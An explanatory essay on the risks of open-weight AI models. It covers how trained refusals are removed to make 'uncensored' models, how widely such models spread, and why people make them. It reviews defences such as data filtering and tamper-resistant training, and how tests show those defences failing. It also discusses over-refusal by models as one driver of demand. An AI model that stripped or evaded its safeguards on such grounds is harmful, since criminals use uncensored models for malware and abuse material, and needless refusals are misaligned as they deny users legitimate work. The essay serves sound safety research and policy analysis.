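OpenAI and Anthropic can decide who uses their restricted models because the models run on the companies' own computers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it at home and alter it. The user is then like a machine's owner who has tools, time and no inspector.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) explains why the usual safeguards don't work for open-weight models. A developer can publish a filter with the model, but users can leave it off. The developer also can't monitor users, suspend them or take the model back. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o too flattering, OpenAI returned to the earlier version. It couldn't do that with gpt-oss-120b, which has over 3 million downloads a month.

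That leaves the refusals trained into the model itself. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) reports that people can remove these at low cost, usually without much damage to the model's other abilities. The change is as permanent as a bypassed door switch, and others can copy it as easily as a jailbreak.

### How many modified models there are

People who remove refusals often publish the results as "uncensored" models, mostly on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. By September 2025, Sokhansanj had searched the site for words such as "uncensored" and found 8,608 repositories, each usually holding one model. Together they had at least 43 million downloads, compared with 38 million for a single ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

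The count of repositories may be too high, because the search terms included "roleplay", which doesn't show that anyone removed a model's refusals. Downloads also overstate the number of users, since one person may download the same model several times. But in Sokhansanj's tests, twenty modified models complied at least partly with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified ones.

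Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found 11,598 uncensored models, but their wider definition includes models that never had safety training. One of these, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had over 19 million downloads.

The most detailed count for 2026 is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers January 2024 to early March 2026. It found 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies that run more easily on home computers, and 547 blends of several models. *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face at the end of February, so about one in 220 was uncensored.

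The number of uncensored models is growing quickly. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 original uncensored models a month until late 2025, when a new tool automated the work, and about 338 a month afterwards. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report from the American broadcaster NPR, reports over 6,000 models altered with one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024. This increase probably exaggerates the overall growth, because some people were already removing refusals in other ways.

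The number of programs built on uncensored models is a better sign of demand than the number of models, since one person with the new tool can publish several models in an afternoon. 10a Labs found about 30 new programs a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. This growth began before the new tool appeared, when uncensored models were becoming easier to install. Some individual models are also popular. *what does abliteration actually cost*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions an altered version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B with around 216,000 downloads.

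Taking models down has little effect once other people have copied them. One account that had published 936 compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, but copies of those models remain available elsewhere.

### Why people make and use them

In *Uncensored Models*, Hartford explains why he makes such models. 30% of the programs that 10a Labs found are built on his models. He thinks a public chatbot should refuse to explain how to build a bomb, but he objects to refusals in a model that people run themselves. He writes, "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He also argues that no single set of values suits every country, party and religion, and that refusals get in the way of legitimate work, such as writing a novel with a murderer in it.

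When machine operators made much the same argument, Okuma replied that other people use the machine too. That reply is weaker for a home computer with one user, but a scammer can use a model on that computer to harm people elsewhere.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the tool that automates removing refusals, objects to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable. He told NPR that this creates a "stifling intellectual climate". More accurate refusals would not satisfy him, because the same companies would still decide what to refuse.

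Users give more varied reasons. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied discussions from 2023 to January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a forum for people who run models on their own computers. Some members complained about "paternalistic" filters, and one compared a restricted model to "a dull knife that can't cut". Their uses for uncensored models included horror stories and erotic role-play.

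But many of their reasons for running open-weight models had nothing to do with removing refusals. One member used a model in therapy and needed to keep patients' data private. Another calculated that a large job would cost $20 in electricity at home and $400 through the cheapest online service.

Other users want help with crime. Lin and colleagues found people on underground forums using uncensored models to write malicious code and break into computers, and some of the erotic role-play they found involved children. 10a Labs used a language model to classify the 1,643 programs it found. The model labeled 25% explicitly malicious and the rest ambiguous, but nobody checked its accuracy. The 25% is also a share of programs, not users, so a program nobody runs counts as much as a popular one.

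Over-refusal is therefore one reason people look for uncensored models, but nobody has measured how common this reason is, either among them or among people who jailbreak hosted models. People also disagree about which refusals are needless. Almost everyone thinks a model should help a novelist with a murder scene. Many also consider erotic fiction about adults harmless, but a developer may train its model to refuse to write it as a matter of policy. That developer could eliminate everything it regards as over-refusal, and users who want such fiction would still look for an uncensored model.

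### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model can't reveal what it never learned, even if its owner removes its refusals. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning certain biology by filtering its training data. The biology was related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself.

Their filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms on a list, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. More than 90% of the training documents contain too few of these terms to need a further check.
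2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, reads the remaining documents and removes those that seem too close to the forbidden subject.

Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. For one, they used only the word list, which removed 8.4% of the documents from the main part of training and 9.4% from a shorter final part. For another, they added the classifier in the final part, and the share removed there fell to 5.0%. The classifier would therefore have kept nearly half of what the word list alone removed from the final part.

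The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general ability. On questions about the forbidden subject, they did no better than chance in one test format, though somewhat better in another.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, while safeguards added after training usually fail within several hundred steps. (In each step, the software adjusts the parameters after processing a small batch of text.) Further training on unrelated Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the safeguards added after training. Honest users often train a model further for their own work and could remove such a safeguard by accident.

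The researchers admit that 10,000 training steps isn't much, because someone who can run 100 can probably run thousands more. They expect good training text to be harder to get than extra steps. The text they used for the attack came from a project that cost over $200,000, and text about real weapons would probably be even harder to obtain.

The main weakness of filtering is that the user can put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert but easy for someone who had read the summary of a particular scientific paper. When the prompt included the summary, the filtered models answered well. An additional safeguard made them worse at using the summary, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and information in the prompt.

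This may not matter much when the information is easy to find, because the user could read it. It matters more if the user has the right papers but can't understand them, since a capable model could explain them.

For a hosted model, the same weakness could be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could leave dangerous knowledge out of its model and keep it in a separate database that only trusted users can access. A vetted virologist would then get full answers from a model that can't give them to anyone else.

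### How close this comes to inherently safe design

Filtering training data comes closer than any other way of limiting a model to inherently safe design, which ISO 12100 ranks above guards. In a machine, an example of such design is a gap too narrow for a hand. Like the filtered model, the gap has no switch to bypass. The machine's owner can still cut the gap wider, and the model's owner can still train it on the missing subject, but both take much more work than defeating an interlock.

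A model's developer, like a lathe's designer, can't remove a hazard that also makes the product useful. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can work against hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

Filtering also doesn't seem to prevent bad behaviour that requires no special knowledge. Other researchers removed abusive and other harmful text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. If so, filtering could make an uncensored model much less useful for building a biological weapon, but hardly less useful for writing fraudulent emails.

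Even for scientific knowledge, the results are mixed. Casper and colleagues mention a study in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, and they think the details of the method may matter a lot. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) supports that view. It compared filtering with "unlearning", in which developers train a finished model to forget something. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, restoring medical knowledge took 1.5 times as much text after filtering out whole documents as after unlearning, but 13 times as much after filtering out individual tokens. Larger models also needed less text to recover the knowledge, relative to the computing used in their original training. Filtering may therefore work less well in the most capable models, which are far larger than any in these experiments.

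### Making refusals harder to remove

Other researchers leave the knowledge in the model and try to make its refusals permanent. For example, during training they simulate attempts to remove the refusals, so that the model learns to keep refusing after such attempts. This is like permanently fastening a door switch to its frame.

These methods have done badly when other people tested them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including five that researchers had specially hardened. It scored each altered model from 0 to 1 on how fully the model answered harmful requests, and counted only alterations that lowered the model's score on a general test by at most 10%. Every model, including the hardened ones, scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering.

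This is a demanding test, because Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each kind of tampering and reported the worst result, but an attacker can also keep trying until something works. Another outside test, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), reached a similar conclusion. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review which found that developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of further training, while outside testers find that the best ones last several hundred.

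Hardening also has to stop nearly everyone who tries to remove a model's refusals, because one person who succeeds can publish the result for everyone else to download. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had published original uncensored models. If a new defence stopped 99% of them, about ten would still succeed.

Some newer methods are meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model more thoroughly than filtering does. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that concentrates this knowledge in one part of the model, which the developer then removes. The experiments used very small models, and according to the paper, the method, like filtering, probably would not stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

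Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the training data and also repeatedly trained the model away from the unwanted subject while it learned everything else. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for something dangerous. Bringing a model with 1 billion parameters up to an unfiltered model's level of medical knowledge then took over 20 times as much further training as it did after filtering alone. But outsiders don't seem to have tested the method yet, and developers' own tests of earlier defences greatly overstated how well those defences worked.

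### Would fewer needless refusals reduce demand?

If owners can remove any refusal, developers could try to give them less reason to, as ISO 14119 recommends for interlocks. The argument is that some people use uncensored models because ordinary ones refuse harmless requests, so fewer people would need an uncensored model if ordinary ones answered those requests.

10a Labs found that some of the people who make compressed copies of models take requests from users, so a novelist who asks for a copy also makes it available to a scammer. If there were fewer honest users, volunteers might make fewer copies, and malicious users might have fewer models to choose from.

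The counterargument is that many users want refusals removed for other reasons. Someone who believes a computer should always obey its owner will object even to a model that refuses one request in a million. Developers also won't give scammers or people seeking forbidden sexual content what they want. And a malicious user needs only one good model, so having fewer to choose from may not make much difference.

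The jump in new models after the automated tool appeared shows that people remove refusals more often when it is easy, but it doesn't show whether over-refusal was their reason. The very low over-refusal rates that Anthropic reports don't help either, because they are for hosted models that nobody outside the company can alter.

To learn why people switch to uncensored models, researchers could collect requests from volunteers who use them and send the same requests to the original models. If the originals answered most of them, refusals probably weren't the main reason for switching. If the originals refused many requests that independent reviewers considered harmless, over-refusal would be a more likely cause. Volunteers would probably leave out their worst requests, though, so the sample would understate harmful use.

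An experiment would give a clearer answer. The maker of an app for running models at home could randomly give new users one of two versions of a model, which refuse harmful requests equally often but differ in how often they refuse harmless ones. After a few months, with the users' permission, researchers could compare how many people in each group had installed an uncensored model. If the numbers were about the same, over-refusal probably isn't an important cause of demand, at least among that app's users. If the group with fewer needless refusals installed far fewer uncensored models, developers would have good reason to reduce over-refusal before spending more on making refusals permanent.
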